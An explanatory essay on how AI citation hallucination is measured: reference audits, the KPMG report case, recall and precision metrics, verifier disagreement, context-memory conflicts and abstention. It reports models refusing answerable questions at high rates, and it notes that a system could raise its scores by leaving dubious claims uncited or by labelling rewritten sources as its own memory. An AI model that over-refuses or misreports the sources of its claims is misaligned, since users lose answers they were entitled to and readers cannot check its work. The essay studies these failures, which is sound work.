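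Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid having to decide who or what wrote each reference. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Some references had always failed to match because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, and that failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022. They treated it as the baseline for ordinary errors and counted only the later excess as AI inventions:

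estimated AI inventions = unmatched references − number expected from the earlier rate

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law papers. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four archives. Most of the increase came from papers with a few bad references each, as one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all.

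The link to AI is indirect but fairly convincing. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and fields whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). The main weakness is the assumption that ordinary matching failures would have stayed at their earlier rate. If researchers had begun citing more material that databases index poorly, some of that change would be mistaken for AI invention.

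The size of the problem is much less certain than its growth. Another audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, checked about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. It found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, discussed it with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive converts to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, based on their sample's average of about 51 references per paper.

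The slightly different dates can't explain a gap of more than twentyfold. Topaz's team tried to identify individual fabrications and separate them from typing errors and shortened titles, so it probably missed some fabrications. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole excess, some of which may be harmless. Both audits show a steep increase, but neither establishes how many invented references there are.

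Review before publication removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained in the published versions. Some invented papers now have entries in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, which could mislead a program that accepts any search result as proof that a paper exists.

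### The KPMG report and the limits of an existence check

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on companies' use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The following year, City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that 40 of the 45 citation titles in *Total Experience* were fake.

The figure comes from GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, whose detailed results are less dramatic. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, found that five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 altered the titles or other details of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. It therefore did not establish that any source was completely invented. A typical citation, "Enhancing Healthcare Navigation Through AI", probably refers to a page called "How Doctolib uses AI to empower healthcare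 practitioners". GPTZero suspects that an AI referencing tool was used because the paraphrasing is so consistent. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the report's claims. Combining its two lists gives this result:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate by GPTZero's standard (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
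| Altered title or details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A strict title check would reject most of the 28 altered citations, including many whose sources do support the claims. It would also catch invented titles if the databases are good enough. But it would accept some citations that mislead readers more seriously, such as real references attached to claims they do not contain. Zhao and colleagues consider these mismatches more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

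KPMG's report claimed that the bank UBS "integrates AI agents across investment advisory, risk management and compliance monitoring" and cited "How UBS Deploys Microsoft AI Platform in Global Operations". This was one of the report's five accurate citations, and the article exists under exactly that title, but GPTZero found no description of AI agents in it. UBS called the claims "factually incorrect" in the Financial Times' *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, and KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated.

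## How support for a claim is checked

Checking support means comparing a claim with the text of its source. Looking up only the source's title would not have exposed the problem with KPMG's UBS citation. The person or model that makes the comparison is called the verifier. The result depends on the verifier and on several decisions made before and after it judges the claim.

### From an answer to a score

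Most evaluations follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim needs, such as what a pronoun refers to.
3. Pair each claim with its citations.
4. Fetch the text of the cited sources.
5. Judge whether the text supports the claim.
6. Combine the judgements into a score.

If an evaluation splits the answer by sentence, a sentence with two claims gets a single verdict. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers about cryptocurrency, instead uses a language model to extract the claims and compare each with the citations next to it. This is more precise, but the number of claims, and therefore the score, depends on how finely the model divides the text.

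A verifier given only sentence 4 of the ferry answer, "They would cost £400,000 a year", can't determine what "they" refers to. Rashkin and colleagues use the term explicature for a sentence rewritten so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. In their example, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

Ordinary software can do most of the pairing of claims with their citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tested reports from 14 models, uses a parser rather than a language model to extract claims and their links from each report's formatting. The formatting doesn't show how much of the preceding text a citation is meant to cover, and the score can change a great deal depending on how much is assumed.

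Mistakes in fetching the source can look like mistakes by the model that wrote the answer. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that giving the verifier only the beginning of each source makes unsupported citations look several times more common than they are. They check overlapping stretches of 600 characters and accept a claim if any single stretch supports it. This method would still miss the support for the ferry's 20% increase if the annual report gave its two totals on different pages. Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a statement, so the evidence can be in several places, but *ALiiCE* (2024) notes that the joined text can be too long for the verifier.

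### People, classifiers and language-model judges

The standard for human evaluation comes from Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the framework built on Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test. Their annotators first read the model's output, with any earlier conversation but without the source, and decided whether they could tell what it meant. If they could, they then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. Hiding the source at first stopped them from using it to guess what a vague sentence meant.

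Five annotators judged each item, and any two of them agreed on whether it was supported in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. About 87% of the understandable answers passed when the model had the source document, compared with 22% to 25% when it did not, so the test can detect a lack of grounding.

Two of the researchers rechecked some of the items and were stricter than the annotators. In one case, the annotators accepted an answer that named John Mayer as the founder of a charity, but the researchers did not, because the source called the founder only "Mayer". Human checking is also slow. Even with practice, annotators averaged more than four minutes per news summary.

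Entailment classifiers are much faster. These models are trained to determine whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In a citation check, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter classifier that returns 1 if the source implies the claim and 0 if it doesn't, with no score for partial support.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), the judge checks whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear in the source and whether anything contradicts them. It returns 1 or 0 with an explanation. Developers can easily change the standard by rewriting the instructions, but this makes results from different studies harder to compare.

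A model used as a judge may also rate its own answers too favorably. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but cautions that this result may have been biased because GPT-4 also wrote those answers.

### Citation recall and precision

ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, computes two scores from these judgements. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement.

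Let φ(*text*, *s*) be 1 if the verifier decides that the text supports statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. For a statement *s*ᵢ with the list of citations *C*ᵢ:

recall(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if *C*ᵢ is not empty and φ(all of *C*ᵢ joined, *s*ᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation recall is the average over all statements. For precision, a citation *c* is irrelevant if both conditions hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0, so it does not support the statement alone
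- φ(the rest of *C*ᵢ joined, *s*ᵢ) = 1, so the other citations are enough without it

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*ᵢ) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Citation precision is the average over all citations. For the ferry answer, the scores depend on whether the verifier accepts arithmetic as support:

| Sentence | Source cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Numbers rose 20% | A | 1 with arithmetic, 0 without | 1 with arithmetic, 0 without |
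| 2. 78% were satisfied | A | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Two more evening sailings | C | 1 | 1 |
| 4. £400,000 a year | C | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Late boats | none | 0 | no citation to score |
| Whole answer, arithmetic accepted | | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| Whole answer, arithmetic rejected | | 1/5 | 1/4 |

A single decision about arithmetic halves both scores. The examples below assume that the verifier accepts it.

If sentence 3 also cited B, the passenger survey, precision would fall from 2/4 to 2/5, because B has no information about evening sailings and C supports the sentence without it. Recall would stay at 2/5, because the citations together would still support the sentence.

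In the original answer, citing B for sentences 2 and 5 would raise both scores to 4/5.

Gao and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. For ordinary ChatGPT answers to factual questions, average recall was 75.3% when scored automatically and 74.7% when scored by people. When the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, the gap widened, with an automatic score of 83.9% and a human score of 79.3%. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from selecting answers that the classifier overrated. Developers who use a classifier to train a model or select answers should measure the result with a different one.

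### Uncited sentences and partial support

ALCE's rule for uncited sentences also penalises harmless ones such as "Here is a summary". In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) try to correct this by leaving out of the score any uncited sentence that no supplied passage supports.

Their rule excludes introductions and common knowledge from the calculation, but it also excludes invented claims that have no citation. Suppose the ferry answer gave the £400,000 cost without a citation. ALCE's recall would still be 2/5, while Qian and colleagues' version would ignore the sentence and give 2/4. Even ALCE's precision would rise, from 2/4 to 2/3, because the answer would have one fewer bad citation. A system could improve these scores by leaving its least reliable claims uncited.

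Partial support is another problem for a verifier that outputs only yes or no. Suppose the model joined sentences 3 and 4 into "The review recommends two more evening sailings, which would cost £400,000 a year", citing C. ALCE would score the new sentence 0, although half of it is correct.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, use three grades instead. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The ferry answer with the joined sentence has four sentences and three citations, which gives these scores:

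| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Three grades | 1.5/4 = 0.375 | 1.5/3 = 0.50 |

The half mark credits the true part of the sentence more fairly, but it also gives partial credit for the invented figure because it appears next to a true statement. Splitting the sentence into two claims would avoid both problems.

To save money, Thakur and colleagues judged only the first citation for each sentence, though systems could give up to 20. This puts answers that combine sources at a disadvantage. If a sentence combined the passenger total from A with the satisfaction figure from B and cited both, the judge would see only A and record partial support for a fully supported sentence.

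### One citation for a whole paragraph

Human writers often put their references at the end of a paragraph. If the ferry answer had no citations except A, B and C after its last sentence, there would be three reasonable ways to score it:

| What the citations cover | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence only | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| The whole paragraph, scored as one statement | 0/1 | 0/3 |
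| Every sentence, scored separately | 4/5 | 4/15 |

Under the first reading, sentences 1 to 4 have no citations. Under the second, the whole paragraph fails because of the £400,000 figure. Under the third, everything except that figure is supported, but precision is low because each sentence now has three citations and needs at most one. All three rows have the same wording and sources, so a study that doesn't explain how it pairs claims with citations leaves out important information.

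### Penalties for extra citations

ALCE can also reject useful citations. *ALiiCE* describes a sentence that makes two claims and cites two sources, one supporting both claims and the other supporting only the second. ALCE counts the latter source as irrelevant, although a reader might well want it.

ALCE can even reject both citations when two sources give the same information. Suppose a sentence gives the 2025 passenger total and the satisfaction figure, and cites A, B and a press release that repeats the total from A. ALCE rejects A because A alone does not support the sentence, and B and the press release are enough without it. It rejects the press release for the same reason. Precision is 1/3, even though removing both rejected citations would leave the passenger total unsupported.

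Qian and colleagues count a citation as relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes a set of other citations that would not be enough without it. All three citations in the example pass. (Their printed formula leaves out the condition that the other citations must be insufficient. Without that condition, an irrelevant citation could pass just by accompanying a good one.)

The change raised GPT-3.5's precision on questions from a Reddit forum from 24.87% under ALCE to 47.24% under the new definition. This moved it from the lowest of seven models given the same examples to the third highest. The other six models gained between 3 and 7 percentage points. ALCE's precision is therefore a poor basis for comparing the accuracy of models that cite different numbers of sources per sentence. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that whether extra citations are good or bad depends on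 the reader's purpose.

### How accurate verifiers are

In *AttributionBench* (2024), Li, Yue and colleagues combined seven sets of human-labelled claims and found that even a GPT-3.5 model specially trained to check support scored only about 80%. They examined more than 300 errors by a version without this training. Over 66% occurred because the model overlooked or misread details, such as a number in the source. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page while the model had only an excerpt, so some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable given that excerpt.

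Leung and colleagues tested eight more recent judges on a report with 624 citations. They had altered about 60% of the report's claims, and only about 115 citations supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores for recognising support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750. The confidence intervals all overlapped, so the test could not show that any judge was better than another, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

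Similar scores can hide opposite faults. The reported rates imply these approximate counts for two of the judges:

| Judge | F1 | Unsupported citations accepted (of 509) | Supported citations rejected (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 71 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 12 | 54 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main fault is rejecting good citations. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of GPT-5.4-mini. A developer who wants to catch bad citations would prefer GPT-OSS-120B, and one who wants to avoid rejecting good ones would prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

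The judges rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. Most were errors such as a wrong date or a reversed cause, which a judge can find by comparing details. Errors are harder to find when the source discusses the right subject but doesn't establish the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested this with real legal citations. When the researchers substituted a different case, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When they kept the case and changed only the page number, the models caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs.

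The models had the text of the wrong page but tended to accept it because it concerned the same legal topic. Some of the accepted pages may have supported the claim, since lawyers who checked a small sample agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, but this disagreement is too small to explain most of the misses. Telling the models to verify the exact page helped, but it also made them reject more valid citations.

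Human labels are also an imperfect reference. Thakur and colleagues had people and GPT-4o grade the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and sources, and the grades matched in 56% of cases. People found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. On a separate set of pairs, agreement rose to 72% when people could see GPT-4o's grade first, perhaps partly because it influenced them. Another person rechecked 537 pairs and agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human graders, but agreement was weak with both (a kappa of 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the human graders).

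### How the verifier changes the result

Goo and colleagues measured how much a reported error rate depends on the verifier. They collected cited answers about scientific research from four open models, some running inside the research agents OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and scored the same answers with five verifiers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest.

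The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were bad. For three of them, Goo and colleagues compared the verdicts on 300 citations. Overall agreement was high, between 83% and 92%, but this is misleading. When nearly all citations pass, two verifiers can agree most of the time without ever flagging the same one. The researchers therefore calculated agreement on the flagged citations alone, which they call negative-specific agreement:

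agreement on flags = 2 × number flagged by both ÷ (number flagged by the first + number flagged by the second)

The overlap score is 1 if two verifiers flag exactly the same citations and 0 if they flag none in common. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the study. AttrScore is a small language model trained to check citations, and DeBERTa is an entailment classifier.

| Pair | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
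|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 10 ÷ 33 = 0.30 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 18 ÷ 66 = 0.27 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 22 ÷ 73 = 0.30 |

The three agreement values are almost equal, but not all for the same reason. DeBERTa flagged four times as many citations as AttrScore, so their agreement could not have exceeded 26 ÷ 66, or 0.39, even if DeBERTa had flagged everything that AttrScore did. Much of their disagreement is a difference in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers and could have reached 0.79, so their 0.30 reflects disagreement about which citations were bad. That value is also the least certain of the three, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.50, because it is based on few flags.

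Goo and colleagues attribute much of the higher rate under strict verifiers to false rejections. On a separate set of scientific claims with human labels, DeBERTa accepted only 25% of the supported claims, while AttrScore accepted 90%. The explanation is plausible, but the research agents' citations had no human labels, so the true error rate is unknown. It can't be calculated from the 25% because DeBERTa must have wrongly rejected a smaller share of the agents' supported citations. If it had rejected three quarters of them, it would have flagged far more than 18% of the agents' citations.

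Two systems may be equally good even if one paper reports 5% unsupported citations and another reports 15%, because the papers may have checked support differently. Readers can compare the figures only if both papers report the verifier, its instructions, the grades it could give and how much of the source it was given. GPT-4o, for example, rejected 54% of the supported claims in Goo and colleagues' labelled test, but it was more lenient than people in Thakur and colleagues' study, which used different instructions and three grades.

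Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the same verifier checks every system. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and people ranked the 45 competing systems similarly (a rank correlation above 0.79), even though they disagreed on 44% of individual grades. For most published results, I would trust the order of the systems more than their percentage scores.

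### What recall and precision leave out

A ferry answer with only sentences 1 and 3 would score 2/2 on both recall and precision, despite leaving out what passengers thought. Finding such omissions requires a separate list of what a good answer should contain. ALCE has such a list for each question, compares the answer with it, and reports the result as a correctness score.

The calculation also leaves out source quality. Eswaran and colleagues separate support from source correctness, meaning whether the answer relied on the right source when several disagree. If a fourth document corrected the 2025 passenger total, an answer that gave the uncorrected figure and cited the annual report would still get a full score. Their human reviewers identified seven types of error that citation checks and automated quality ratings did not reliably catch.

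The scores also do not measure causal faithfulness, which is whether the model used the cited passage to write the sentence. Gao and colleagues tested a system that answered factual questions from model memory and then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. Its citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model had the passages while writing. The low score came from poor matches between the sentences and the passages. When an attached passage did support its sentence, the citation scored the same as if the model had used that passage.

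## Keeping out information the sources do not contain

Gao and colleagues built that system to answer from memory. Other models draw on memory even when instructed to use only the documents.

### Why the instruction is hard to obey

A language model computes each word from both the text it is given and its numerical weights, which store what it learned in training. The calculation doesn't label words with their origin. A developer can't switch off the stored information either, because the model needs the same weights to interpret the text, for example to connect "late boats" with delays.

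Researchers have looked for parts of the network that handle only the supplied text or only the model's memory. Some attention heads, which control how words in the text influence one another, seem to favour the supplied text, and others the model's memory. According to *Memory vs. Context* (2026), however, earlier experiments showed that these heads can switch roles when the conflict between text and memory changes slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably make a model follow the supplied text.

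### What counts as absent

Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test is a workable way to decide whether a source contains a piece of information, though some cases are close. The table applies the test to the ferry documents.

| Case | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Passengers complained most about delays. | Passengers were furious about delays. |
| Arithmetic | 22% of respondents did not report being satisfied. | 22% of respondents were dissatisfied. |
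| Conclusion from two documents | The survey year was also a year of rising passenger numbers. | The review recommended more sailings because boats were late. |
| Common knowledge | Ferries travel by water. | Most ferry services lose money. |
| Background definition | A timetable lists departure times. | Evening sailings are those after 6 p.m. |
| True fact that no document states | None | The harbour bridge opened in 1998. |

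The subtraction in the second row is correct, but some of the 22% may have given a neutral answer. In the third row, the survey reports late boats and the review recommends more sailings, but neither document connects the two. That kind of error is easy to miss because each half of the claim has a real source.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets similar limits on combining facts. If a text says that Bob's mother was born in New York, it doesn't follow that Bob was born there, unless the text also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The paper's hardest example is "Ali lives in Paris", which could mean Paris, Texas. It accepts that Ali lives in France once the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. That conclusion depends on geography that the text doesn't contain, and it is only probable, since a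 visitor from Texas could take the same train.

There is no agreed boundary for what counts as common knowledge or a definition. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) passes claims that "do not require grounding", so a judge has to decide which claims those are. Adding a definition is risky because a source may use the term differently. For example, if the timetable review counts sailings after 5 p.m. as evening ones, the 6 p.m. definition misrepresents its recommendation.

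### Strict and mixed rules

A strict rule excludes any information the sources do not contain, even if it is true. Its great advantage is that a reader who has the documents can check the whole answer without trusting the model's memory, and any unsupported sentence is an error.

A mixed rule lets the model add information from its training if it leaves the addition uncited or labels it. This helps most when the documents are incomplete or wrong. A test passage in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) advises people with toothache to avoid painkillers, sand off the decay and apply motor oil to the tooth. Under a strict rule, the model can report this advice but can't warn that it is dangerous unless the warning appears in another document.

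The mixed rule is weaker if it leaves remembered material uncited, because readers of the ferry answer could not tell whether its uncited sentence about late boats was missing a citation by mistake or came from the model's memory.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, tested a method in which each statement cites either a word-for-word extract from a document or a passage the model writes from memory, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The model should refuse only if it cannot answer the question from either the documents or its memory.

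RAEL (Rational Attribution and Elaboration) has the model review the documents, consider what it already knows, write out its references and then answer. One example asks for the capital of the country where governments signed the Treaty on European Union. A document places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. The model supplies Amsterdam from memory, with a confidence of 0.8, and cites both the document and its memory.

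The researchers also trained models to follow the procedure with a method called INTRALIGN. To set the target confidence, they had the model write several passages from memory and calculated the share that contained the right answer. They then tested INTRALIGN on about 500 questions with five retrieved documents each. The table compares it with FRONT, a method that can cite only documents, on Llama-3.1-70B. All figures are percentages.

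| Where the answer was | FRONT: accuracy | INTRALIGN: accuracy | INTRALIGN: recall, document citations | INTRALIGN: recall, memory citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and memory | 76.65 | 85.72 | 68.45 | 88.10 |
| Documents only | 65.24 | 71.25 | 54.42 | 82.07 |
| Memory only | 56.06 | 75.64 | 62.01 | 89.82 |

When the documents lacked the answer, the mixed method was nearly 20 points more accurate, which is good evidence for the completeness argument. FRONT still answered 56% of those questions correctly. Some of these answers may have followed from several documents together, but the model probably took many from memory despite the restriction on what it could cite.

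The high recall for memory citations is less impressive, since the model wrote both the claim and the evidence for it. A passage from memory can support a claim perfectly and still be false. The confidence score is supposed to warn the reader, and Shen and colleagues measured its accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the memory passages into bins by stated confidence and calculated

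ECE = sum over bins of (share of passages in the bin) × |share that are correct − average stated confidence|

For Llama-3.1-70B on the memory-only questions, the error was 0.09, so stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. The passages can be unreliable even when the error is low. For example, a model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has an error of zero.

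The labels can also be wrong. On questions that only the documents could answer, between 5.4% and 15.4% of the passages labelled as memory contained the answer, depending on the method and model. The models had presumably rewritten the documents and presented the result as their own knowledge. Shen and colleagues call this plagiarism but don't penalise it, because a good rewrite may be more helpful. However, the wrong label keeps readers from knowing that there is a document they could check.

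The opposite error appears in the paper's own example, an answer about Olivia Rodrigo's album *Guts*. The source document dates the album to 2022, but the answer gives 8 September 2023 and cites an extract from the document that contains no date. The answer's date must have come from somewhere else, presumably the model's memory. Errors like this are a reason to use the strict rule where readers need to check every claim.

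### When the documents lack the answer

A document can be highly relevant and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave its name to the "Page Not Found" error. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is relevant but does not name the laboratory.

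Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer. Formally, a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in that context. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the definition identifies when a question can be answered from the sources alone, even if that answer is wrong.

They tested models from 2024 on three sets of questions and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each context, a task on which it agreed with human labels for 93% of 115 examples. Supplying documents made the models abstain less:

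| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is appropriate, because the documents did answer some of the questions. More worryingly, Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and to 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that any additional text makes a model more confident.

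The larger models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly from insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. Joren and colleagues count them as successes because they allow an ideal model to combine documents with memory. Answers that relied on memory break the sources-only rule, so a developer who measures only accuracy would reward violations.

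In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested abstention more directly with over 30 models. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then had language models damage the question or the text, for instance by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. A competent model should still answer after mild damage, but after stronger damage it should refuse and give a code for the reason.

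With one document, Claude-4-Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With several documents, it fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also chose the right reason, and models often chose "missing information" when the problem was something else. A refusal for the wrong reason still spares the reader an invented answer, so the scores overstate the danger. Missing information, which is the problem with the ferry's £400,000, was also among the easiest defects for models to recognise.

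### The price of abstaining

Telling a model to abstain reduces invented answers but also makes it refuse questions it could have answered. In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. The answerable questions were mildly damaged, so GPT-4o would probably refuse fewer ordinary ones.

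How cautious a system should be depends on the cost of each error. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are answerable. At GPT-4o's rates, a system would answer about 9 of the 200 unanswerable questions and needlessly refuse about 480 of the others. An invented, bolder system that misses 40% of necessary refusals and wrongly refuses 5% of answerable questions would make 80 and 40 such errors. The cautious system is better only if answering an unanswerable question does at least

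(480 − 40) ÷ (80 − 9) ≈ 6.2

times as much harm as a needless refusal. That may well be true for drug doses, but it is unlikely for ferry timetables.

Models can also refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to whether the documents contain the answer. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite documents in the style of Reddit posts, a Llama-3.1-8B model's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, even when a document still contained the answer.

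Joren and colleagues moved the decision out of the prompt. A separate program combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and withholds answers below a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold by comparing two quantities:

- coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions
- selective accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by more than 10% over using confidence alone in the best case, which was Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage. It did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer was less successful, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

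A system may also be able to search for the missing information. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe one that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers. This could avoid some needless refusals, but it cannot find a cost that nobody has published.

### When the documents contradict the model's memory

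Language models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older tests of this tendency that had very different results. In a 2021 test, models gave the answer they had learned in training in 47% of cases after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In a 2024 test, models followed fluent passages that contradicted their training 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

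Sun and colleagues controlled for this by first identifying the answers each model gave consistently. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model consistently answered that debris from an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

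In one study, six models were told to ignore their own beliefs and answer multiple-choice questions from the passage alone. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2, the most advanced of the six, had the largest gap, with accuracy about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its memory. Some resistance to implausible claims is reassuring in a general assistant, but here it breaks the instruction, and greater capability alone evidently doesn't make a model follow that instruction better.

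The reverse instruction failed too. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer only from memory and treat the passage as a distraction, its accuracy depended heavily on the passage:

| Passage supplied | GPT-5.2's accuracy from memory |
|---|---|
| Agrees with its belief | 89.2% |
| Implausible contradiction | 71.8% |
| Plausible contradiction | 33.7% |

Making the instruction stronger or weaker changed the scores but not this pattern. The model could not exclude its memory or the passage when instructed to.

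Conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. Repeating the passage in the prompt also improved answers that had to be based on it. Both results suggest a model keeps to its sources better when it works closely from their wording.

Language-model verifiers have the same problem, because they also draw on what they learned in training. In the toothache case, GPT-4o rejected an answer because its advice was dangerous, even though the answer faithfully repeated the passage. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the judges. An automatic check of the sources-only rule may therefore be least reliable when a source is surprising, which is also when the writing model is most likely to depart from the source.

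### When the model adds detail to an answer it has

Even when the documents contain everything the user asked for, a model may add a date, a cause or an example from memory. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests whether models avoid doing this. Each prompt has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request that the document can satisfy, and an instruction to use only the document. A response passes only if it answers the request and the document supports every claim that needs support.

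The first requirement stops models from scoring well with answers that are grounded but useless. In one of the benchmark's examples, the request is for the main reasons revenue fell, and the disqualified response states only that the company faced challenges.

In the standings of December 2025, the best model failed about a quarter of the time:

| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
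| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

All of these models predate the leading systems of late 2026. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5, so a newer model can be worse at keeping to a document. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6% when it launched the benchmark with 1,719 examples. The current version uses different judges, so its lower scores don't show that models have become worse.

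The all-or-nothing score makes individual claims look less reliable than they are. If a response has 20 claims and each is grounded with probability 0.985, independently of the others, the whole response passes with probability

0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.74

A score like Gemini 2.5 Pro's could therefore result from only 1.5% of claims being ungrounded.

The judges are a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people considered about 252 grounded and 68 not. The reported rates imply these counts:

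| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

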